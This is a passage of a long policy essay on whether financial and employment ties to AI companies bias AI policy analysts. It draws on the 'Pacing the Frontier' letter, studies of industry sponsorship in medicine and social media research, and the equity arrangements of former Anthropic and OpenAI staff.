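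On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about AI that does the research needed to build better AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this work. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed.

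Defenders take the letter as proof that people with shares in AI companies can argue for restraint. A supporter, thezvi, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the number of signatures was itself a reason for hope. In a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer spoke of "serious warnings from the people building them" and treated the signers' closeness to the companies as a reason to listen.

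The signatures alone are fairly weak evidence, because the signers gave up little. By the test in *Decoding Intentions*, signing was not much of a costly signal. The signers asked only for the ability to slow down. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, wrote beside her signature that building this capacity was "not the same as deciding when, or whether, to use it". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees were not defying them by signing.

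Some of the comments are better evidence. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Both men expressed these views under their own names, even though a long halt would presumably lower the value of OpenAI's shares.

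Critics answer that a slowdown may protect the leading firms. Suppose a smaller company is a year behind Anthropic. If a rule makes every company work at half speed, the smaller one needs two years to reach Anthropic's current level, and Anthropic has an extra year to sell the better product. But if the rule holds back only the most advanced models, the smaller company can catch up. The signers didn't specify in the letter which kind of rule they wanted, so readers can't tell from it whether the request would help their employers.

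Some signers had similar worries. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called himself "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands. The timing gave sceptics another reason for doubt, because much of the technology industry had signed a letter defending open models days earlier. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed that letter, although the company denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models.

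The letter is also limited evidence about policy analysts, because most of the signers build or test models for a living. Companies compete fiercely for people who do this work. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes the most sought-after researchers as having pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars and considerable freedom to speak in public. A think-tank analyst who hopes for a job at one of these companies has much less bargaining power.

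Two people with policy backgrounds did sign, both while working for AI companies. Ben Buchanan, who had worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, was a consultant to Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to AVERI, had co-written its auditing paper that January while at a think tank, and signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Experts evidently move into the companies as well as out of them, which is why Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for auditors in both directions.

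### Which questions need inside knowledge

Company experience helps most with questions about what happens inside a company, such as whether a safety test would catch a dangerous model, how well a developer protects its models from theft, and whether managers listen to their safety staff before a release. An analyst who has never seen this work can easily propose a rule that sounds strict but is simple to evade.

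Even on these questions, the advantage fades with time. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 has no direct experience of how it tested its 2026 models, but any shares she kept still give her an interest in the company. Auditors with no stake in the companies could learn much of what only insiders know now if companies let them interview staff and see training processes, governance records and the inner workings of models, as Brundage and colleagues want. Governments would then have less need of analysts with ties.

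Many other questions in AI policy need little of this knowledge. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, lawyers and economists can work out whether the developer or the customer should bear the loss. If the facts are in dispute, a court can order the company to hand over its records. Competition policy also needs little of it, because regulators can demand companies' contracts and prices. The AI Now Institute, which studies the concentration of power in the AI industry, does not accept corporate funding, and the Federal Trade Commission invited its leaders to become advisers in 2021.

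Research on jobs relies mainly on employment statistics and surveys, although AI companies have useful records of what people do with their products. Brundage wrote that the subjects he wanted to study after leaving OpenAI included AI's effects on work and taxation. In the same post, he asked to hear from people with expertise in economics or public policy. A legislator deciding whether to tax robots or retrain workers should probably consult people with that expertise first.

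## Whether company ties change what researchers conclude

Both groups of critics assume that company ties change what analysts write, and most defenders accept that this can happen. The cases of Helen Toner and Holden Karnofsky can't show whether it does, because nobody knows what either would have written without their ties. Studies that compare many researchers can provide better evidence. The best ones come from medicine, where thousands of trials test similar products and the manufacturer's preferred result is obvious.

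### Drug and device studies

The standard summary of this research is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Lundh and four colleagues gathered 75 papers, each comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

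The reviewers found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked well, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 out of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio for conclusions runs from 1.19 to 1.51, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. Only four papers compared findings about harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

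Careless methods don't explain the gap, because sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. This finding rests on only six papers, but it is probably the most relevant to policy analysts, who have a lot of freedom in how they word their conclusions.

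The review could not separate several possible causes. A company may pay only for trials of drugs it already has good reason to think will work, and so get favourable results honestly. It may also test its drug against a weak rival, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), suggested poor choice of rivals and selective publication as explanations. Its odds ratio of 4.05 can't be compared directly with Cochrane's risk ratio, because an odds ratio above 1 is higher than the risk ratio for the same data. If half of independent studies favoured a product, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that about 80% of sponsored ones did.

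Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated some of these causes by collecting double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different sponsors had compared exactly the same drugs. For example, Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all her data, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Oostrom also found that companies tend to test better drugs and choose weaker rivals, but that can't explain the 49%, because she compared trials of the same drugs.

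Most of the difference came from which trials were published. Trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller for trials that researchers had registered in advance. Company money therefore seems to have mainly changed which results doctors read, and there is much less sign that it changed how researchers ran the trials. Think tanks don't generally register their papers in advance, so outsiders can't tell if an analyst quietly drops a project that would embarrass a company.

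Industry sponsorship doesn't always lead to results that favor the sponsor. In preclinical studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, those without industry sponsorship reported larger benefits, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. One plausible reason is that companies need accurate results to decide whether to pay for human trials, while academics need results they can publish.

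### Doctors who make recommendations

Writing a treatment guideline is closer to a policy analyst's job than running a trial is, because the doctor weighs other people's evidence and tells others what to do. In *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of whether experts with financial ties to a company recommend its products more often.

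Documents by authors with company ties recommended a drug 1.26 times as often as documents by authors without ties, according to a summary of the same review, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. If 50 out of 100 documents by authors without ties recommended a drug, about 63 out of 100 by authors with ties would. The ratio combines 21 studies of several kinds of document. For guidelines alone it is also 1.26, but *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.69, so ties may have made no difference to guidelines.

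Even if ties caused the whole gap, most of the experts with ties who recommended a drug would have recommended it anyway. Ties may not have caused all of it, because a specialist who admires a drug is more likely both to recommend it and to get a consulting contract from its manufacturer. Nejstgaard and colleagues warn about this kind of confounding and say they can't tell whether non-financial conflicts affect recommendations. Medical research therefore offers little guidance on the effects of old friendships or loyalty to a former employer.

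It offers little on share ownership either. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* checked 45 Danish guidelines and found that 135 of their 254 authors had ties to companies. Most had been consultants, advisers, employees or paid speakers, and only ten held shares. Only one guideline included a statement about conflicts, and it covered just three people, so readers knew little about these ties.

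### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Researchers who study technology companies also fail to disclose many of their ties. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, each of which owns at least one social media platform. They counted jobs, funding and papers written with company employees as ties, but only within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every job and funding tie by hand.

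| Evidence of a tie to one of the four companies | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| An author gives the company as an employer | 8% |
| An author declares a competing interest | 13% |
| Any sign of a tie in the published article | 20% |
| Any tie, including those in public records | 49% |

The researchers found a tie for 42% of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests. Disclosure did not clearly improve over time.

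The 49% figure doesn't estimate how many articles are biased. Past collaboration was the most common tie, and someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee has much less at stake than someone who owns Microsoft shares. A tie to any of the four companies also counted, whichever platform the article was about. But the search probably missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records, only 14% of the years in which an editor had received company money appeared in the public records. They had no way to find shares, board seats or most consulting, which are among the ties that matter most for AI policy analysts.

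Ties were also common among editors and peer reviewers. A third of the academic editors had one, as did 30% of the 82 peer reviewers whom the journals named. None of these ties appeared in the published articles. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie, though this assumes that anonymous reviewers had ties about as often as named ones.

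Only 21% of authors in the field had such a tie, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. But authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. Companies may help people become prominent, or they may seek out people who already are, and the data can't show which.

The researchers tested whether authors with company ties wrote about different subjects, but not whether they reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. Ties were unusually common in research on the sharing of misinformation, which often concerns why users pass on false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. That would make sense if companies preferred research that blames users. However, ties were about as common as average in research on mental health, where the companies also have a lot to lose, so the pattern only partly fits this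 explanation.

Readers of an article can search for its authors' ties, and counting only the disclosed ones may mislead them. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received awards or fellowships, but that they found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge the company's money. One figure counts people and the other counts papers, so they don't give a rate of non-disclosure, but they suggest the same thing as the later study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't think most of these researchers meant to hide anything. They guess that the researchers see the ties as irrelevant to their work.

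### How company research can tilt without fraud

The same paper explains how researchers with honest data can still favour a company through the way they design a study. In a study of whether Facebook improved well-being, for instance, Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold, accepting a result if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election was stricter. It found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. Chance alone would produce an effect at least that large 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after a correction for having tested many outcomes. The researchers treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

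Correcting for many tests is good practice, so neither choice was improper on its own. The complaint is that a possible benefit was held to a lower standard of evidence than a possible harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate an argument, so the complaint would be stronger if someone had checked all of Meta's published studies. An analyst has similar freedom in deciding how much evidence to require before recommending a rule. She could accept a company's account of its safety testing fairly readily but demand much firmer proof that the testing had failed.

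In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) studied AI research itself. They sorted about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 by the funders acknowledged in each. Technology companies and other industry funders supported 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The median citation count for those papers was 86, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no stated funding.

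The other differences named in the title are small. Industry-funded papers cited one another slightly more than expected, but this tendency was stronger in the other two groups. The work cited by industry-funded papers was 4.79 years old on average, against 5.03 for papers without funding, a gap of about three months. Because the sorting relied on acknowledgements, some papers with company money probably ended up in the wrong group. The study measured attention and citation habits, and did not examine what the papers concluded. It gives some reason to think that companies fund prominent work, or that their money helps make work prominent, but no reason to think that they changed what researchers concluded.

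### Think tanks and university energy centres

There is much less research on policy writing. In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, Freeman (2023) looked at press coverage of American arms and the war in Ukraine and found that think tanks that received money from the arms industry regularly backed policies that would benefit their funders, without disclosing the apparent conflict. He reported "a clear correlation" between funding and recommendations, but said he had not tried to establish that one caused the other. His employer, the Quincy Institute, is a Washington think tank that argues for military restraint, so it also had a position in the debate.

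In 2021, the institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft, published an article on think tanks that work on nuclear weapons and take money from companies with an interest in those weapons. The authors acknowledged that they did not know how these millions of dollars had influenced the think tanks' work. Few think tanks reveal which donor paid for which report. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* cites a finding that 18 of the top 50 American think tanks disclose nothing about their funders.

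Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, used software to score how positively the centres' reports described natural gas and renewable energy. The study covered more than a million sentences from 26 centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. Centres with fossil-fuel money wrote more favourably about gas than about renewables, while centres that depended less on such money wrote more favourably about renewables.

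Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, reject this conclusion. Bordoff runs an energy centre at Columbia University, where Almond also teaches, so he had a professional interest in the dispute. One serious objection they raise is that the software can't measure attitudes towards a fuel. For example, a sentence about strong growth in demand for gas sounds positive without recommending anything. Such errors would matter little if they affected every centre equally, but centres with fossil-fuel donors may publish more reports on gas markets. The software would then count a difference in subject as a difference in opinion. Even if the scoring were perfect, oil companies might have given money to centres that already liked gas.

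None of these researchers studied AI policy analysts, and none followed the same think-tank author before and after a tie began. Anyone who estimates how much company ties influence AI policy papers is therefore extrapolating from other fields, mostly medicine. The medical studies give some reason to expect conclusions to favour the company modestly, but they can't show whether an AI policy paper would then support more regulation or less. A drug company benefits when a study finds that its drug works, whereas an AI company may gain or lose from a licensing law.

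### Selection, influence and choice of subject

Suppose 50 of 100 analysts think AI developers should need a licence and the other 50 disagree. An AI company that opposes licences funds 16 of the opponents and four of the supporters. Because of this choice, known as industrial selection, a survey would find that 80% of the funded analysts opposed licences, compared with about 43% of the rest, even though nobody had changed their mind.

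Now suppose the company funds ten opponents and ten supporters of licences, and the money leads six of the supporters to change their minds. Again, 80% of the funded analysts oppose licences, compared with 50% of the rest. A researcher who surveyed opinions only after the funding would see a large gap in either case and could not tell whether the money had changed anyone's mind.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a medical example of selection. Drug companies funded and promoted heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and many of those researchers became leaders in the field. The companies did not have to persuade them of anything. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia* gives an example of influence. It quotes Supran, a researcher who had dealt with the oil industry and said that "my only association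 with them was positive". He thought such treatment could make people feel they owed something in return, and said his own view changed only when he looked into the industry's politics. Miles Brundage's statement that his work at OpenAI must have contained some bias is similar evidence. Both men were describing themselves, though, and people are not very good at knowing why they believe things.

Ties may also change what people study, as when tobacco companies paid for research on possible causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A study of food-industry research projects found that 40% concerned lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Selection could also explain those figures, since companies could have picked scientists who already worked on exercise. Bias in the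 choice of topic is the hardest kind for readers to notice, because they can check every claim in a paper without learning what its author chose not to write about.

The right remedy depends on why company ties and analysts' opinions are connected. If shares influence analysts, selling the shares should help. If companies and funders select people who already agree with them, selling the shares would not change those people's opinions, and think tanks would need a wider range of donors and recruits. Past jobs probably involve both selection and influence, because people tend to join companies they already think well of and then spend years among colleagues who think the same.

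### How researchers could test AI policy analysts

A better study would follow the same analysts over time. Researchers would record when each analyst's job, shares, board seat or other tie began and ended, and collect the analyst's papers, testimony and comments on bills. People who didn't know who wrote each document would then score how strict its proposals were and, separately, whether the analyst's own company would gain from them. Without the second score, researchers could not tell an analyst who wanted strict rules for the public's sake from one who wanted them to hurt a competitor.

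The study would also need to compare these analysts with similar analysts who have no ties, because opinions about AI change quickly for other reasons. Suppose an analyst's papers average eight out of ten for strictness in the two years before she receives shares and six in the two years after. Over the same period, the average for comparable analysts without shares falls from eight to seven. The estimated effect of the shares is then a drop of one point, not two.

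The timing of changes in an analyst's papers would help to separate selection from influence. If her papers were becoming milder long before she had any contact with the company, it probably chose her partly for her views. If they changed soon after she received shares in the company and changed back after she sold them, influence is more likely. A change in the last few months before she took a job there would be ambiguous, since she might have been hoping for the offer.

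It is also hard to judge a tie's effect by comparing work written with and without it. Brundage could publish more freely after he left OpenAI, so any difference between his earlier and later papers could come from the company's restrictions as well as from bias. Other researchers leave because they already disagree with their employer. The ties in Karnofsky's household began years before he wrote for Carnegie, so there is little policy work from before them to compare.

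Researchers would learn most from changes in analysts' financial interests that the analysts did not choose. The rise in Anthropic's valuation, for example, made its shareholders much richer whatever they thought about AI policy. If money influences analysts, the views of those who held shares throughout should have shifted in the company's favour more than those of former colleagues who had already sold. But people who keep their shares may have more faith in the company to begin with, which weakens the comparison. Random selection would work better, and although companies are unlikely to fill board seats that way, a fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among its finalists by lottery. Researchers could then compare what the winners and losers wrote several years later.

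AI policy analysts with company ties are probably few enough that two or three unusual people could change a study's result. Researchers would also need far better records of ties than the public ones that missed most of the editors' funding. Some think tanks hold confidential declarations and could share them with the names removed. But the field is so small that the dates of a job and a few papers would identify many of the analysts, so they would have to agree to the sharing.

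## Company shares held by former employees who work on policy

Someone who leaves an AI company for a think tank often keeps equity that she may not be able to sell for years. She may have little choice about keeping it until the company goes public, although critics who ask why an analyst still owns shares in her old employer sometimes assume otherwise.

### How equity works for someone who leaves

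AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which employees earn gradually through vesting. On a common four-year schedule, a quarter of the grant vests after the first year and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly instalments. An employee granted 4,000 shares who resigns after two and a half years keeps 2,500 and loses the rest.

Some employees receive options, which let them buy shares at a price fixed in advance. Many companies give employees who leave about 90 days to use their options. A former employee may therefore have to spend a lot of cash, and pay tax on a paper profit, to get shares she can't yet sell. Others receive restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later at no charge. Private companies often deliver these shares only when the company goes public or is bought, so a former employee may receive her first shares two years after leaving. For years,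 OpenAI used its own arrangement, profit participation units, which gave staff a claim on part of the company's future profits.

Shareholders in a private company usually need its cooperation to sell. Occasionally it arranges a sale in which investors, or the company itself, buy equity from staff at a set price, and it decides who may take part. The Information reported that Anthropic's first such sale, in 2025, let current and former staff with two years' service sell up to 20% of their equity, with a limit of $2 million each. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million in past sales but former employees only $2 million. OpenAI then agreed to treat the two groups alike. Unlike an owner of publicly traded shares, an analyst who criticises her old employer could reasonably worry about being left out of the next sale.

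When a company goes public, its existing shareholders normally accept a lock-up, a contract that stops them from selling for a while so that they don't flood the market. *Shares eligible for future sale*, a model text for prospectuses from the law firm Cooley, sets out the separate waiting periods under American securities law. Someone who has not been an affiliate of the company (a director or top executive, for example) in the previous three months may sell shares she has owned for six months if the company is up to date with its public reports. Once she has owned them for a year, she may sell without conditions. Most former staff will have met these requirements long before the lock-up ends.

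### What Anthropic's flotation changed

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. Existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, and the company issued the rest. But the prospectus let some insiders sell on the open market from the first day of trading. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), these were current and former employees and consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders.

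EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported from a draft of the filing that the limit was 10% of what that group held under the lock-up. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, said more simply that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. The table gives the first release and the later ones that MarketWatch lists.

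| Date | Most shares that become available |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |

MarketWatch does not say who owns the shares in the later releases, so the totals don't show how much a particular former employee may sell on each date. The very large release after the annual results fits Pollard's report that many employees must wait until spring for most of their shares. Releases continue over the following year. So by early December 2026, a former Anthropic researcher at a think tank had probably been able to sell about a tenth of her holding. She probably couldn't hedge the rest, because lock-ups usually forbid trades that pass the risk to somebody else.

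The flotation will therefore eventually allow former employees to sell their shares. An analyst who wrote about Anthropic in 2025 could truthfully say that she couldn't sell most of hers, but if she still has them at the end of 2027, she will have chosen to keep them. She will also be able to tell readers what they are worth on any given day, which was hard when the only prices came from occasional private deals. Readers still won't be able to look up her holding, because American rules on reporting share ownership cover directors, senior officers and very large shareholders, but not ordinary former staff.

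### What a rule could cost or earn a shareholder

Suppose an analyst earns $150,000 a year at a think tank and has $1.5 million of shares in her former employer. Congress is considering a rule that would make every AI company test its models for longer before releasing them. The delays would reduce the value of her shares by 4%. She would lose $60,000, or 40% of her annual salary.

Suppose the bill also requires a licence, which her old company can easily afford but several of its competitors can't. Testing still takes 4% off the company's value, but customers who switch from those competitors add 6%. The company ends up worth 2% more, and she gains $30,000. The second bill is stricter, but her shares give her a reason to support it and oppose the first. A reader who assumes that shareholders always dislike regulation would correct for her bias in the wrong direction.

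She stands to gain or lose far less from any one paper, because a single paper rarely decides whether a bill passes. If her paper made the testing rule one percentage point more likely, it would cost her $600 on average. Few people would knowingly distort their research for that amount. The incentive is stronger when the policy is more severe or the analyst more influential. If a long global pause would halve the company's value, making that pause one percentage point more likely would cost her $7,500 on average. Someone who advises a senator directly may shift the odds by much more than a point.

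This arithmetic is a fairly good defence against the charge that former employees sell their opinions. It is a weaker defence against the charge of unconscious bias, because people can be biased without working out the odds. Someone who is counting on her shares to pay for a house may find it unpleasant to think hard about a policy that would make the shares worthless.

Ordinary movements in the share price are also much larger than the effect of most rules. Anthropic's shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November and at $111.78 on 2 December, according to Lee's *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (2026). A holding worth $1.5 million would have grown to just over $2 million in that week. The analyst could hardly notice a $60,000 loss from a testing rule among changes that large, but she would see from them how much of her wealth depends on one company.

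Her $1.5 million is modest by Anthropic's standards. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a reported total of $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, an average of nearly $44 million. Most have less than that because the earliest staff own so much. Someone with $44 million would lose about $1.75 million in a 4% fall, more than eleven years of the think-tank salary.

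### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI could put much more direct pressure on people who left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that its exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date, and that staff who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested. Those who signed also agreed not to reveal that the clause existed.

A non-disparagement clause restricts a policy analyst far more than a confidentiality agreement does. It bars her from writing that OpenAI's published safety rules are too weak, even if every fact she relies on is public. A confidentiality agreement would allow that criticism.

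Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI then required departing employees to sign to keep their vested equity. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, he estimated that the equity he was giving up would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth.

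The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision for doing so should not have been in the company's documents and that he had not known about it. Piper then published details of company papers that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, including the power to exclude them from share sales. Altman's signature was on some of them. He may not have read them closely, but that is a poor defence for a chief executive. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

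OpenAI's threat to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement could work as long as people believed it and signed. This weakens OpenAI's best argument, which was that it had never carried out the threat. Readers also couldn't tell who was bound by the agreement. Forum users asked whether former OpenAI staff who had gone to work on AI safety for the American and British governments had signed, and anyone who had could not have said so without breaking the agreement.

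The clause also created a far stronger incentive than shares normally do. In the example above, a paper that made a testing rule slightly more likely cost the analyst $600 on average. Kokotajlo expected to lose all his vested equity just for keeping the right to criticise OpenAI, whether or not anyone acted on his criticism.

### What Kokotajlo did next

After OpenAI's reversal, Kokotajlo could keep his equity. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that it was worth about $1.7 million and that he had been prepared to lose it. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

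He later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. In an October 2024 *Time* article, he and Dean Ball, who held rather different views on regulation, proposed that AI companies disclose important new capabilities and the goals they train their models to pursue, publish their safety arguments, and protect whistleblowers.

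Readers of this work have good reason to ask whether he still owns the equity and how much it is worth, because a former employee's conflict of interest can grow with the company's valuation. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025, so a $1.7 million stake held throughout that period could have become nearly $10 million before dilution.

Even a reader who knew the exact size of his shareholding would struggle to tell which way it might bias him. Forecasts of very powerful AI within a few years could make investors keener on OpenAI, and might also persuade governments to restrain it. His transparency proposals would probably cost OpenAI little, but so might many proposals from people who own no shares.

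His refusal to sign is better evidence of his motives than the size of his stake. It was a costly signal, in the sense used in *Decoding Intentions*, because he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth to stay free to speak. Few analysts have given such good evidence that money doesn't decide what they say. He could still be biased in other ways. He left OpenAI because he distrusted it, and it then threatened him with a large loss, so he might well judge it too harshly.

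### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. He also held equity in Gray Swan, a startup that sells tools for finding and fixing weaknesses in AI systems. Critics of the bill pointed out that it would make developers hire auditors, and that Gray Swan might become one.

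The direction of this conflict was clearer than it is for shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, because a firm that sells safety testing gains customers when the law requires more testing.

Hendrycks gave up his stake that summer and said he would stay on as an unpaid adviser. He told TechCrunch that he had divested "in order to send a clear signal", and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. The challenge was fair, since many of them had money in companies the bill could have affected.

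The critics were right that he had a conflict of interest, but the shares are a poor explanation for his views, because his organisation had gathered signatures for its statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, well before Gray Swan's public launch. Selling the shares meant that he would no longer make money from the bill through Gray Swan, and his opponents had to argue about the bill itself. But it couldn't undo any influence the stake had already had on his work, and as an adviser he presumably still wanted the firm to succeed. Outsiders can't tell how much he gave up, because Gray Swan was a very young private company whose shares had no market price.

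### Keeping, selling, pledging or giving up control

A former employee with shares in her old company can do four things with them. For each option, the table shows who would bear the loss on the analyst's $1.5 million of shares if a new rule later cut the company's value by 4%.

| What she does with the shares | Her own loss | Loss to others |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | $60,000 | None |
| Sells them all before the rule | None | The buyers lose $60,000 |
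| Pledges 80% to charity but has not yet given it | $12,000 | The charities lose $48,000 |
| Puts them in a trust that has not yet sold them | $60,000 | None |

Keeping the shares costs nothing and leaves the whole conflict in place. According to Lee, Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes and can outvote everyone else, so Holden Karnofsky's argument about the voting rights of his wife's shares hardly applies to an ordinary former employee. The public may never learn that someone has kept shares. Miles Brundage, for example, doesn't mention whether he has any in his posts about leaving OpenAI and starting AVERI.

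**Selling the shares** is the most complete remedy for the financial interest, but it can be expensive. If nearly all of the $1.5 million is profit and the analyst pays 30% in tax, she owes about $450,000 for the year she sells. Federal officials who must sell to avoid a conflict can postpone the tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but think-tank staff have no such right. Congress could extend it to them, though voters might dislike a tax break for wealthy former AI company employees.

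An analyst can also run into trouble over when she sells. If she sells on Monday and publishes a damning paper about the company on Thursday, she will look as if she avoided a loss she expected to cause. She can prevent this by fixing the sale dates long in advance. *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO* describes the usual method, a preset plan under a federal rule called 10b5-1, which requires a waiting period between adopting the plan and the first sale. These plans are meant to protect people from accusations of insider trading, but they don't remove the conflict while she waits, since she still wants a high price on every sale date.

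An analyst can go further and put her shares in a blind trust, where an independent trustee manages the assets and doesn't tell her what he buys or sells. This works well for somebody with a varied portfolio, but badly for an analyst whose only large asset is a block of Anthropic shares, because she knows what she put in. For this reason, US ethics rules generally treat the original assets as an official's own interest until the trustee has sold them or they are worth very little. If the trustee sells the shares quickly, the result is much the same as if the analyst had sold them herself, except that she doesn't have to choose the date.

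People who pledge shares to charity often haven't sold them. Anthropic's founders, for example, can withdraw their pledge, and its value depends on the share price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the latest private share price in October, and the listing price added more than $30 billion to that value within a month. A founder who cares about the causes she has chosen has a strong reason to want a high share price, even if she spends none of the money on herself.

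A company can increase this interest by matching donations. Anthropic has matched some employees' donations at up to 3-to-1, according to Canelakes. If the analyst with $1.5 million in shares pledges half of them and the company adds three shares for each one, the charities can expect $3 million. A 4% fall in the share price would then cost the charities $120,000 and cost her $30,000 on the half she kept. If she cares as much about the charities' money as her own, the matched pledge raises her stake in the rule from $60,000 to $150,000.

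Donating shares is much better than promising to donate them, provided the charity sells them at once. But former staff may need the company's permission to donate. The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* reported that OpenAI took about 18 months longer than promised to open a donation scheme to current and former employees with eligible shares, and then gave them little time to take part. An analyst who gives to groups that work on AI policy may also be helping to pay her own colleagues or a future employer.

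While Anthropic was still private, *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, suggested a way round the ban on selling shares. In its example, an employee called Alice wants to give $100,000 to a training programme for AI safety researchers. She contributes $25,000 of stock and Anthropic adds $75,000. Dave, a donor with cash, pays the programme straight away and takes over the gains or losses on the stock. Alice no longer has a financial interest in those shares, but Dave does, which is a problem if he also funds AI policy research.

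## Think-tank leaders on Anthropic's oversight trust

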